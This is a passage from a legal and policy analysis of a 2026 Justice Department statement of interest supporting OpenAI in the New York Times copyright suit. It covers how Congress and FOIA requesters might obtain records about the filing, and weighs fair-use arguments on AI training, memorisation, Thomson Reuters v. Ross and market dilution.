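None of them appears to have publicly promised to investigate the statement, and they have other plans. Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026) reports that Raskin has said law firms that made deals with Trump can expect subpoenas. Garcia has told members of Trump's family and senior officials to preserve documents. Blumenthal has been investigating donations to the White House ballroom. That inquiry could involve the same companies, because several of the Chamber of Progress's corporate partners donated, but donation records would not show who helped with a court filing.

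At least one of the seven original signers will leave the House, because Krishnamoorthi gave up his seat to run for the Senate. The other six probably kept their seats, given how well their party did. If Balint and Ross stay on the Judiciary Committee, they could ask Raskin to adopt their questions as the committee's own.

### From a request to a document

Raskin could begin by sending the same questions on the committee's letterhead. The department would then have to negotiate, at least by its own account of the law. In practice, the two sides trade concessions. A committee might drop its demand for every draft in return for a briefing, or its staff might read papers at the department without taking copies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) traces this practice to George Washington, who decided that the executive should normally give Congress what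 it asks for but could withhold papers whose release would harm the public.

Negotiations will probably be harder than usual in 2027. White House Counsel Will Scharf has told agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). *Trump's DOJ Is Already Working to Undermine Congressional Oversight* (Shorman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also sent letters to leading Democrats suggesting that aggressive investigations could lead to criminal charges. Legal experts widely dismissed the threat because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for their official work.

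The same letters preview a more serious argument, that a committee needs a "legitimate legislative purpose". Raskin should be able to meet that test because Congress writes copyright law, and the White House asked Congress in March to consider legislation on AI and copyright. A committee could also be considering a bill that would require the department to consult the Copyright Office, or to tell judges when an outside group helped with a statement of interest. Naming such a bill in the first letter would help.

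If negotiation fails, the committee can issue a subpoena. The department can then raise several objections:

- **Deliberations.** Officials may need to give frank advice before a decision, so the executive branch claims a privilege over drafts, recommendations and internal debate. It generally covers opinions and not plain facts. Courts have also held that it gives way when there is reason to believe officials did something wrong, but the lawmakers have no such evidence so far.
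- **Attorney work product.** This protects what lawyers prepare for litigation, including their notes and drafts. The department wrote the statement for a live lawsuit, so the label fits even though the department is not a party. Congressional committees have long maintained that they don't have to honour this protection, which comes from the rules for courts.
- **Pending litigation.** The department often declines to discuss an open case. The objection is weaker than usual here because the department has no client or claim to protect in Stein's court, and it will weaken further once he rules.
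- **Presidential communications.** This privilege protects the president's own confidential discussions, and those of close advisers, about presidential decisions. It is harder to overcome than the privilege for ordinary deliberations.

The committee can vote to reject these objections and ask the full House to hold Blanche in contempt. A federal prosecutor, who works for Blanche, then decides whether to pursue criminal contempt charges. Chapman notes in *Democrats' plans to investigate Trump could hit a wall nobody expected* that Congress has held attorneys general in contempt three times since 2012 with little effect.

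The remaining step is a civil suit asking a judge to order the department to comply. The House is better placed than the Senate to bring one, because the statute that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court largely excludes federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

A suit can take years. In October 2011 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Attorney General Eric Holder over Fast and Furious, an operation in which federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns. The dispute came to centre on internal papers about how the department had responded to Congress's questions. In June 2012 President Obama claimed privilege and the House held Holder in contempt, and in August the committee sued. In January 2016 a judge accepted that the privilege for deliberations could apply against Congress, but ordered the department to hand over papers whose contents it had already made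 public. By then, more than four years after the subpoena, Holder had left office. At that pace, a committee that issued a subpoena in February 2027 would get its ruling in 2031, two years after the end of Trump's term.

### Which papers are easiest to withhold

The drafts of the statement are the easiest records for the department to withhold because they are both deliberative and lawyers' work. Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to expose them. In June 2019, the first Trump administration similarly asserted privilege over deliberative papers about adding a citizenship question to the census, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's published volume for that year. A committee might do better to ask for a list of the drafts with their dates and recipients, which would contain much less advice.

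The other documents used to prepare the statement would vary in how well they are protected from disclosure. A memo on the weaknesses of OpenAI's case would have the same protection as a draft. An email asking the Copyright Office for comments might also be privileged, but whether anyone sent it is a fact, which the department would struggle to justify hiding.

Congress can get this answer without the department. It can ask Perlmutter, whose duties as Register include advising Congress, whether anyone at the department contacted her office before 1 September. The administration might object that she can't disclose executive branch discussions, but if there were none, there would be nothing to protect and she could say so. A committee could also ask the Patent and Trademark Office the same question, though its director answers to the Commerce Secretary and would probably need the White House's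 approval to testify.

The Justice Department should also find it fairly hard to refuse to say who proposed and approved the statement, since that information is mostly factual. Congress would have a harder time getting an answer if the proposal came from the president or a close adviser.

Messages from outside companies are the hardest for the Justice Department to withhold. A company that lobbies the department is pursuing its own interests, so its memo is not internal government advice, and the department's lawyers did not write it. A list of the companies' names would reveal even less about anyone's legal thinking.

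The administration has prepared one possible defence, executive privilege. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), published in August, concludes that the president's privilege can cover communications with people outside government. The communications must relate to an official presidential decision, involve or reflect communications with the president or direct advisers, and be confidential. If an investor called a senior White House aide to urge the president to support OpenAI in court, the administration could try to claim privilege over that call. It would be much harder to claim privilege over a memo that a company's lawyer emailed to the Civil Division, unless the memo reflected a conversation with the White House.

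The opinion does not bind a court, but it could still cause months of delay because the department will assume in negotiations that its own lawyers are right. Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, called the opinion "strange" and argued that it exaggerated the state of the law. Schiff (2026) and other senators worried that the White House wanted it as a pretext for telling private advisers to defy subpoenas.

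### Asking the companies instead

A committee could bypass the Justice Department by subpoenaing OpenAI, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress, which would have their own copies of anything they sent to the department. They also have less reason than Blanche to fight, since a long public dispute over whether they helped write a government filing would embarrass them even if they hadn't.

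On 20 November, three days after Axios reported the draft letter, Trump made it harder for Congress to get answers. His new executive order directs federal contractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged. Contractors that don't comply could lose their contracts and be barred from future government work, the law firm Sidley warned its clients. In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, Tillipman (2026) argues that companies must now choose between an immediate threat to their business and contempt proceedings later.

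The order's timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because Democrats had made government contracts a main target of their planned investigations. But the order could affect both Microsoft, a large federal contractor, and OpenAI, which has done government work. A venture capital firm or advocacy group without federal contracts would be free to answer. That makes Andreessen Horowitz a sensible place to start, particularly since it had publicly asked for a statement of interest on AI training.

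### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a newspaper, an author or one of the lawmakers, request records from a federal agency. The requester doesn't have to give a reason and can sue if the agency refuses or takes too long, so in this respect a FOIA request gives an ordinary citizen a stronger position than the letter gives the members who signed it. It is unclear whether anyone has filed a request about the statement.

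Under FOIA, an agency has to release existing records but doesn't have to explain its policies or create new documents, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out, so a requester could not make the department answer the letter's questions about process. The law also doesn't cover the president's closest staff, though it does cover the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which the Chamber of Progress had written to.

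The main obstacle to a Freedom of Information Act request is Exemption 5, which covers "inter-agency or intra-agency" memos and letters that a private party could not obtain from the agency in a lawsuit. The department would use it to withhold drafts, legal analysis and most internal email. A message from OpenAI appears to fall outside the exemption, because OpenAI is not an agency.

In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether messages from outsiders could count as "intra-agency". The Interior Department was deciding how to allocate scarce water in Oregon and California, and the Klamath Tribes sent it documents supporting their claims. An association of irrigators who wanted the same water requested the documents. The department argued that the tribes were in effect its advisers, but the justices unanimously disagreed. Some lower courts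 had treated a paid consultant's report as an internal document because a consultant advises the agency much as an employee would. The tribes were arguing for their own interests against competitors for the water, so their messages did not qualify.

OpenAI's position would be similar. If it sent the Justice Department a memo on fair use, it was seeking the government's support against the Times in a dispute only one of them could win. The same reasoning would apply to a memo from a publisher. A different exemption protects confidential business information, and OpenAI might claim it for parts of its memo, but it would hardly cover an argument about copyright law.

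The department could have one better argument for withholding its messages. In 2005 it filed a statement of interest in a patent suit against the maker of the BlackBerry, because government employees relied on the devices. A law firm later requested its communications with the company. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Richmond held that Exemption 5 could protect such messages, but only those sent after the department and the company had agreed to pursue a shared legal interest. The court said that simply being on the same side was not enough.

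That ruling wouldn't bind a court in New York or Washington. Relying on it would also be awkward, because the department would have to show that it had agreed to work with OpenAI, which is close to what the lawmakers suspect. The ruling would also give the least protection to the earliest messages, which are the most likely to show whether a company prompted the filing.

A requester could also file FOIA requests with the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office for any messages from the Justice Department about the statement. The offices could probably withhold the contents of those messages, but if the requester sued, they would normally have to list what they withheld, with dates, senders and recipients. That list could settle the complaint about consultation without revealing any legal advice.

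## The argument that training is a separate, transformative use

The lawmakers did not challenge the Justice Department's reading of copyright law, but Judge Stein has to decide whether it is right. The department argues that a court should judge the copying for training separately from anything the finished model writes, and that this copying is highly transformative because a developer's purpose in copying an article is very different from the journalist's purpose in writing it. Recent rulings on language models support the claim that training is transformative well. The department is partly right about separation, but it takes the claim too far.

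### How the department builds the argument

The department addresses only training, one of the three stages that Stein described. Citing the Constitution and several Supreme Court cases, it argues that copyright exists mainly to benefit the public and rewards authors as a means to that end. The publishers could quote the same cases, since copyright is supposed to produce new work by rewarding authors. But here the department encourages Stein to start from what the public gains from language models.

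The department takes its rule about separate uses from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision under which the same image can infringe in one use and be fair in another. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of pictures from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series to Condé Nast for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The Court ruled only on the 2016 licence and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. It held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the licensed picture both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince.

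The department cites *Authors Guild v. Google* as an example of this method within a single lawsuit. The federal appeals court in New York, whose rulings bind Stein, decided the case in 2015. Judge Chin had earlier rejected a settlement in the case, which concerned Google's scanning of books. Google's users could search the books and see short snippets of text, and libraries could download digital copies of the books they had supplied. The court considered the search function, the snippets and the library copies in turn, and approved all three.

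The department then compares the newspaper's purpose with OpenAI's. A newspaper publishes a report to inform or entertain readers, for example by telling them that a flood has put a town under water. OpenAI copies the report so that software can learn statistical patterns in written text, such as that "banks" often follows "burst its". The department considers this a difference in kind and calls training "transformative—spectacularly so", quoting *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup in California. It adds that OpenAI's commercial motive changes little, because news reporting, criticism and most of the other typical fair uses that Congress listed are usually commercial too.

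### The comparison with Google v. Oracle

The department also relies on *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming system Oracle owned, so that programmers who knew Java could write apps for Android phones. The Court held that this was fair use. The department reasons that if exact copying was transformative in that case, then copying an article to teach a model how words relate to each other is also transformative.

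The comparison to *Google v. Oracle* is weaker than the department suggests. The justices stressed that the lines of code Google copied were functional, a bit like the labels on a set of controls, and further from the core of copyright than most computer programs. Google also took only what programmers needed to use their existing skills, and wrote millions of lines of its own. Newspaper articles are much closer to the core of copyright, and OpenAI copied whole articles. The case does show that word-for-word copying for a commercial product can be fair use, and that a court may consider what the product lets other people create.

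### The second and third factors

The department covers the nature of the work and the amount copied in one footnote. It says that both factors "likely" support fair use.

On the nature of the work, the department argues only that a transformative purpose affects this factor too. It does not make the easier argument that news is largely factual, possibly because it wants its reasoning to cover the book authors, many of whom write novels.

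The department concedes that developers copy entire works. But it cites *Authors Guild*, where the appeals court wrote that the amount copied matters less than the amount "thereby made accessible to a public" that might use it as a substitute. The department argues that training alone makes nothing accessible to the public, and that at most a very small fraction of outputs would reveal protected text.

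This argument is respectable, and it rests on a precedent that binds Stein. But if ChatGPT often reproduced long passages in its outputs, this factor would weigh against OpenAI under the department's own test.

### Whether training can be judged without its outputs

Training and output are separate acts. Training happens months before output, and a developer can be liable for one and not the other. *Warhol* supports treating them separately in that sense. The department goes further, telling Stein that legal questions about outputs should have no bearing on whether training is transformative, "or any other aspect" of it. But *Warhol* does not establish that evidence about one use is irrelevant to another.

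The first fair-use factor concerns the purpose of the copying, and developers train language models for what they can produce. The department itself describes the purpose in terms of outputs, saying that OpenAI copied the articles to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. If useful outputs help show that training is transformative, it's hard to see why infringing outputs should be excluded from the analysis.

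*Authors Guild* poses the same difficulty for this argument. The appeals court approved the scanning because the search function benefited the public, and it looked closely at how much text the snippets revealed. Google had limited each snippet to about an eighth of a page and permanently blocked parts of every book. Although the court treated the uses separately, it considered how the scans would be used when it judged the scanning.

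The department could reply that a court should judge a tool by how it normally works, and that a handful of word-for-word outputs among millions of ordinary ones doesn't change what OpenAI was trying to build. That is a good reason to give such outputs little weight, but Stein would have to look at the evidence about them first.

Matthew Sag, the law professor who supports most of the filing, agrees that training and output are distinct uses but finds the department a little too categorical in separating them. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces stories closely copying J. K. Rowling's characters, plots and prose. He argues that it would be very artificial to say those stories are no evidence of why the developer copied the books. He would have courts analyse each use separately but consider a developer's conduct at the output stage when judging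 training.

That is a better rule than the department's, and it would do OpenAI little harm if reproduction is as rare as the company claims. Sag also thinks people give too much weight to cherry-picked examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles under abnormal conditions.

### Non-expressive use and its critics

Sag's support for the department rests on the idea of non-expressive use, which means copying that does not show readers the author's expression. The department never uses the term. The idea comes from cases about earlier technologies, including search engines and plagiarism checkers. A plagiarism checker stores students' essays in full and compares new essays with them. Nobody reads the stored essays for their content, and a federal appeals court held in 2009 that storing them was fair use.

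Those older tools mostly produced facts about texts, such as whether one essay matched another, whereas a language model produces prose. The Copyright Office argued in its May 2025 report that training is not inherently non-expressive, because a model absorbs how writers select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents.

The usual answer is that copyright protects a particular text, and nobody owns the craft of writing. A model that learns how reporters tend to open a flood story has taken nothing that belongs to the Times. That seems right as long as the model has learned the craft and hasn't stored the story.

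The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in an amicus brief to Stein that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that even a transformative purpose would not settle the question of fair use. It also argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older rulings OpenAI and Microsoft rely on, and that *Authors Guild* and *Google v. Oracle* concerned different situations.

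*Warhol* gives this position some support. The justices held that adding new meaning or expression is not enough by itself. When a commercial use has the same or a very similar purpose to the original, the first factor will probably count against the copier unless there is another justification. The department takes the use-by-use rule from *Warhol* but does not discuss this part of the decision.

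Much then depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. OpenAI's copying can accurately be described as a way to build a language model or as a way to sell written answers to people who want information. The first purpose is nothing like a newspaper's, but the second overlaps with it, at least when someone asks ChatGPT about the news. People also use ChatGPT for things a newspaper does not do, such as translating emails and debugging code, which favours the department's position.

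The Copyright Alliance also cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision that binds Stein. A scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied eight journal articles to keep for research, and the appeals court in New York held that this was not fair use. The case shows that learning from a work does not automatically excuse copying it. But the scientist wanted the articles to read, which is what the journal sold them for, so the copying was not much like training a model.

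### When a model memorises articles

Memorisation is the hardest problem for a strict line between training and output. Suppose the flood report appeared on hundreds of websites and the model can now recite it. The recital would be an output, but the model acquired the ability during training. US copyright law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which a person can reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A model that can recite the report arguably fits that definition before any user types a question. The Copyright Office similarly wrote in its report that whether a model counts as a copy depends on whether it has retained substantial protected expression.

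The department does not address this possibility. It treats reproduction as a problem that may arise at the output stage, where a court can deal with it case by case.

*Bartz* gives OpenAI some support. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training fair. But unlike the Times, those authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and Alsup wrote that they would have had a different case if it had. The department acknowledges that the *Bartz* authors challenged only the inputs, so the ruling can't show that outputs are irrelevant when a plaintiff challenges them too.

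The evidence on memorisation is also less clear than either side suggests. OpenAI's expert found few verbatim outputs, but counted only what users received after any filters were applied, so the model may have memorised much more. Tests in which an expert tries to force a model to reproduce articles can overstate how often users receive copied text, because ordinary users rarely behave that way. Infringement also does not require a verbatim match. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the book authors' claims about outputs, finding that a detailed ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* could be similar enough to the novel to infringe.

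If Stein finds that training is fair but that some outputs infringe, he will have to decide what OpenAI must do about it. The Times has asked for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in footnote 15 that any order about future conduct should go no further than the plaintiffs need for complete relief, and that rare reproductions could not justify shutting down training or ChatGPT's outputs in general.

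The department cites *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited judges' power to issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. A closer precedent would be *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 patent case which held that a winning plaintiff is not automatically entitled to an order stopping the infringement. The department is still probably right that a judge should not destroy a model over a few bad outputs if the training was lawful.

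The same footnote also warns against "massive liability", but its reasoning on this point is weaker. *CASA* was about court orders, whereas Congress set the scale of damages for past infringement in the Copyright Act. The footnote would also be of little use to OpenAI if Stein found that the training itself infringed, because complete relief might then require a remedy for the training.

### How OpenAI obtained the copies

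The largest gap in the department's analysis is the collection stage. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that the department sidesteps whether training on pirated works is fair use. Limiting a brief to one question is normal, but the department's conclusion is broader than its analysis. The department asks Stein to reject "any argument" that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law, which would include an argument that OpenAI trained on stolen copies.

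The omission matters most to the book authors, who accuse OpenAI of downloading books from pirate libraries. For the newspapers, the question is mainly how the company collected articles from their websites.

*Bartz* shows how much can depend on this. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup reached three conclusions:

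- Training the models on the books was fair use.
- Scanning the printed books that Anthropic had bought was fair use too, because the company replaced each paper copy with a digital one.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent company library was not fair use, and the later use of some of them for training did not excuse it.

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this a "somewhat nuanced path" through the problem. Before a trial over the pirated books could begin, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The Justice Department quotes *Bartz* four times but does not mention the pirated library.

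Alsup reached his result on piracy with the same method the department recommends to Stein. He treated the library copies as a separate use, so the transformative purpose of training did not count in their favor. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, by contrast, Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for, which favored the company on this point. A strict use-by-use analysis could therefore protect OpenAI's training from complaints about outputs while leaving the company open to claims over how it collected books. Even if Stein accepts the department's entire argument, OpenAI could owe a great deal of money if the book authors prove their accusation.

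### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Four weeks after the department filed, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against a company that had trained an AI system on copyrighted text. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether such training can be fair use. The ruling does not bind Stein, but he is likely to read the opinion carefully.

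Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, only passages from the opinions, which anyone may copy.

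In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes and that this was not fair use. The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

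The court's treatment of training is awkward for the department. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges accepted that training was an "intermediate step" that arguably made the use slightly different, but after considering the product ROSS was building, they called the use "minimally transformative at best". On the department's reasoning, ROSS should have had a strong case, because it copied text to teach software a pattern and the copies revealed nothing to the public. ROSS apparently agreed, since it pointed the judges to the department's statement before they ruled. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported.

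*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges also distinguished the two precedents that matter most to the department. Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. The software cases, including *Google v. Oracle*, allowed copying that was necessary to make programs work together. ROSS could have written its questions from the roughly ten million free court opinions it had, but it used the headnotes because that was easier.

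Bibas had decided the third factor in ROSS's favour because the public never saw the headnotes, which is the argument the department makes for OpenAI. The Third Circuit again differed from him, asking whether ROSS had taken more than it needed and deciding that it had. If Stein asked the same question, OpenAI would have to show why it needed the publishers' articles in particular.

OpenAI is still in a much better position than ROSS was. The Third Circuit stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI. It wrote nothing new and did one job, which Westlaw already did. ChatGPT does many jobs, and most of them don't compete with a newspaper. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a piece for the Copyright Alliance, sees more danger for AI companies in the opinion. Brinsa thinks it is a mistake to read the opinion as a ruling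 on ChatGPT, but that other courts may adopt its method. Brinsa's reading is probably the better one. A judge who followed the Third Circuit could easily find OpenAI's training transformative, but only after considering what ChatGPT is for.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

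The department could not have discussed the Third Circuit's opinion on 1 September, but it also does not mention Bibas's ruling, which was more than 18 months old by then. It had no duty to cite a Delaware ruling that does not bind Stein. But its brief presents the government's considered view of AI training, and it would have been more convincing if it had explained why ROSS lost.

The Third Circuit decided only the questions Bibas had sent it for early appeal, so the rest of the case can now continue in Delaware. ROSS normally has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, or longer if it first asked the Third Circuit to reconsider. It is unclear whether the company, which shut down its research service in 2021, will seek Supreme Court review.

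## The argument about harm to the market, licensing and national security

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of copying on the market for a work. It is probably the publishers' best chance, because judges in recent rulings on language models have called training highly transformative. When the first factor strongly favours the copier, the copyright owner generally has to win decisively on the fourth, as Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The Justice Department tells Stein that training causes no legally relevant harm, and supports this with several claims about business and national security. Its legal argument is fairly strong, at least for news, but it gives no evidence for most of its business claims.

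### What counts as harm

The department starts with *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 Supreme Court case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parody, like a harsh book review, can reduce sales of the original, but the Court held that such losses count only when the copy takes the original's place. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the book-scanning case that binds Stein, the appeals court added that a few lost sales are not enough. The copying has to reveal enough of the text to give people a serious alternative to buying it.

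The U.S. Department of Justice concludes that training cannot cause this market harm because the public never sees the training copies. It argues that an output can cause it only if it closely resembles the protected parts of an article. In its view, an output that competes with an article in different words doesn't count, however many readers it draws away, because copyright doesn't let anyone own a genre. The department accepts that close copies might cause real harm, but says they should be considered when assessing outputs, not training.

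*Authors Guild* contains an example that would help the department, which quotes the court's general point but not the example. The appeals court imagined a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet from a biography and no longer needs the book. The biographer loses a sale, but only because the snippet supplied a fact, and copyright doesn't protect facts. Someone who asks ChatGPT when the flood barrier failed, and then doesn't read the newspaper, is in much the same position as the student.

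The department then weighs public benefits against any harm, as *Google v. Oracle* allows under the fourth factor. It points to people who use language models to write stories, songs and scripts. It also says authors at the Times use them to "conceptualize and edit" articles, though its source is a Futurism story whose headline describes a "stern warning" from the Times to freelancers about AI. The department also cites a writer with a background in physics teaching who used a model to challenge common claims about data centres' water use.

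Few people would deny that language models are useful, though single examples don't show how large the benefit is. The harder question is which benefits count. Under *Google v. Oracle*, courts consider whether the benefits relate to copyright's concern with new creative work. Chhabria therefore gave little weight to a model's ability to help someone with their taxes, and found that public benefits "slightly" favoured Meta. The department thinks the benefits "far outweigh" any competitive harm.

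### Market dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". Experts could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even when they tried to force it, and the law does not count the lost licence fees as market harm.

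Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could often win. People can use a language model to produce a book in a fraction of the time it takes to write one. If a reader buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the model's book has replaced the person's, even if no sentences match. Under *Campbell*, only substitution counts, and Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution". In his view, copyright exists above all to give people a reason to write, and a flood of competing books weakens that reason whether or not any of them copies text.

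Chhabria expected the harm to vary among authors. He thought Agatha Christie would keep her readers, but a new writer of similar talent might never find any. He also thought a model that gave accurate information about current events could badly hurt print news, because people mainly want a news article to tell them clearly what happened.

He also limited the theory to the extra harm that comes from training on copyrighted books. The right comparison is with a world in which developers train language models without those books, not a world without language models.

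The plaintiffs hardly argued dilution, so it did not decide the case. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books shortly after Llama 3 came out. The plaintiffs replied with a few pages from an expert about AI-written books on Amazon. Those pages did not show that Llama could write such books, that they competed with the plaintiffs' books, or that they had reduced the plaintiffs' sales. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to a jury if the plaintiffs had presented usable evidence of dilution.

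### The department's objections to dilution

The department correctly calls Chhabria's discussion dicta, meaning comments that were not necessary to the result. A ruling from a trial court in California would not bind Stein anyway.

It adds that Chhabria adopted the theory "without the benefit of briefing", which is a little unfair. The authors, whose side he took on dilution, gave him almost no argument for it, but he had heard the case against it. His opinion cites a law professors' brief and an article by Matthew Sag that opposed the theory, as well as discussion at the hearing.

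A more important objection is that Chhabria treated training and outputs as one use. Training copies do not replace anything by themselves, but the Copyright Act requires courts to consider a use's effect on the market, and effects usually come later. The appeals court considered later effects when it judged Google's scans.

The department also argues that Chhabria ignored substantial similarity, the rule that a work infringes only if it closely resembles protected parts of another. This is its best objection, but the training copies are complete, so their similarity to the articles is not in doubt. The disagreement is over whether market harm from those copies counts only if it comes through outputs that resemble the articles. *Authors Guild* suggests that it does, although that case concerned a search tool that could not generate text.

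### Which losses count

A hypothetical example shows how much this disagreement can matter. A developer trains a chatbot on a newspaper's archive. The newspaper then loses 100 subscribers because the chatbot reproduces its articles, and another 150 because the chatbot uses the same facts to write competing articles in new words.

| View | Losses that count against training | Losses that count against outputs |
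|---|---|---|
| The department | None | The 100 |
| Sag | The 100, if the chatbot reproduces articles routinely | The 100 |
| Chhabria | Up to 250 | The 100 |

The last column is the same in every row because of ordinary copyright law, not *Kadrey*, which was not about outputs. An article written in new words is not a copy, so the 150 can count only against training, if they count at all. Even the 100 might not defeat fair use, since a court could see them as a small loss for a large newspaper.

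The table gives "up to 250" for Chhabria because he excludes losses that a chatbot trained only on free or licensed text would also have caused. If such a chatbot would have drawn away 110 of the 150, only 40 count, and the total against training falls to 140.

This subtraction could be large for news, because a chatbot can get the day's facts by fetching web pages while it answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked Stein for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If so, some of the publishers' losses may have little to do with training.

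Stein could count the 100 fairly easily. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, a 2024 case about free digital copies of books, the appeals court in New York inferred harm to the market without sales data from the publishers. The 150 are much harder to count because of the Roosevelt example. News may be one of the markets where dilution is most likely, but its readers are mostly looking for facts. Some of the novelists suing OpenAI could bring a clearer dilution claim than the Times if they can show lost sales.

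### Joan Didion and Ernest Hemingway

The department illustrates its objection with the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argues that by Chhabria's logic, she should have owed Hemingway money every time she published, because her training and her writing would have been a single use and her work competed with other authors' work.

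The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks learning from copied text is wrong in itself. Didion copied Hemingway's sentences word for word to improve her own, and charging her for it would be absurd.

This argument does not work well against Chhabria, whose test is whether conduct of the same sort, if widespread, would substantially harm the market. He wrote that competing works created one at a time could have only a limited effect, so Didion would almost certainly win under his test.

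Judge Alsup had made a very similar comparison in *Bartz*, writing that complaining about competition from a trained model was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more books. Chhabria replied, in a passage the department does not mention, that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little effort.

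OpenAI's copying also differs from Didion's because OpenAI copied millions of articles in full to build a product it sells. Didion typed out stories for herself, and her memory of them was not a copy in the legal sense.

The department could answer that scale changes only the amount of competition, and that copyright allows competition. Hemingway's estate could not sue a novelist merely for writing 10,000 books a year in his style. But that novelist might not have copied anything, whereas OpenAI did, so it needs a defence, and the strength of that defence depends partly on how much harm the copying does. Scale is therefore relevant if competition from new works counts as harm, which the Didion comparison does not settle.

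### Rulings and scholarship since Kadrey

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* ruled two days apart in June 2025, and their disagreement remains. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, identifies asserted market harm as one of the points on which they disagreed.

The main academic work against dilution is Edward Lee's 2026 article *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny*, which the department cites twice. Lee, a law professor, argues that a genre is an idea nobody can own, so competition within a genre cannot be a copyright injury. He is an expert on the subject but also actively supports one side. He runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks the AI lawsuits, and contributed to one of the 20 briefs from which OpenAI published extracts in October.

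Groups outside the AI industry also oppose the dilution theory. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) argued that Chhabria had invented a theory that *Campbell* rules out and that would count speculative or long-term losses as harm. The EFF opposes the theory too. Werdmuller's *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* (2026), which is otherwise critical of AI companies, considered the EFF's argument important to note.

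On the other side, the Copyright Office took the danger of dilution seriously in its 2025 report. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that dilution is central to two suits that book publishers recently filed against Google and Meta. These publishers know from *Kadrey* what evidence Chhabria wanted, so they should be able to present a much better case than the thirteen authors did.

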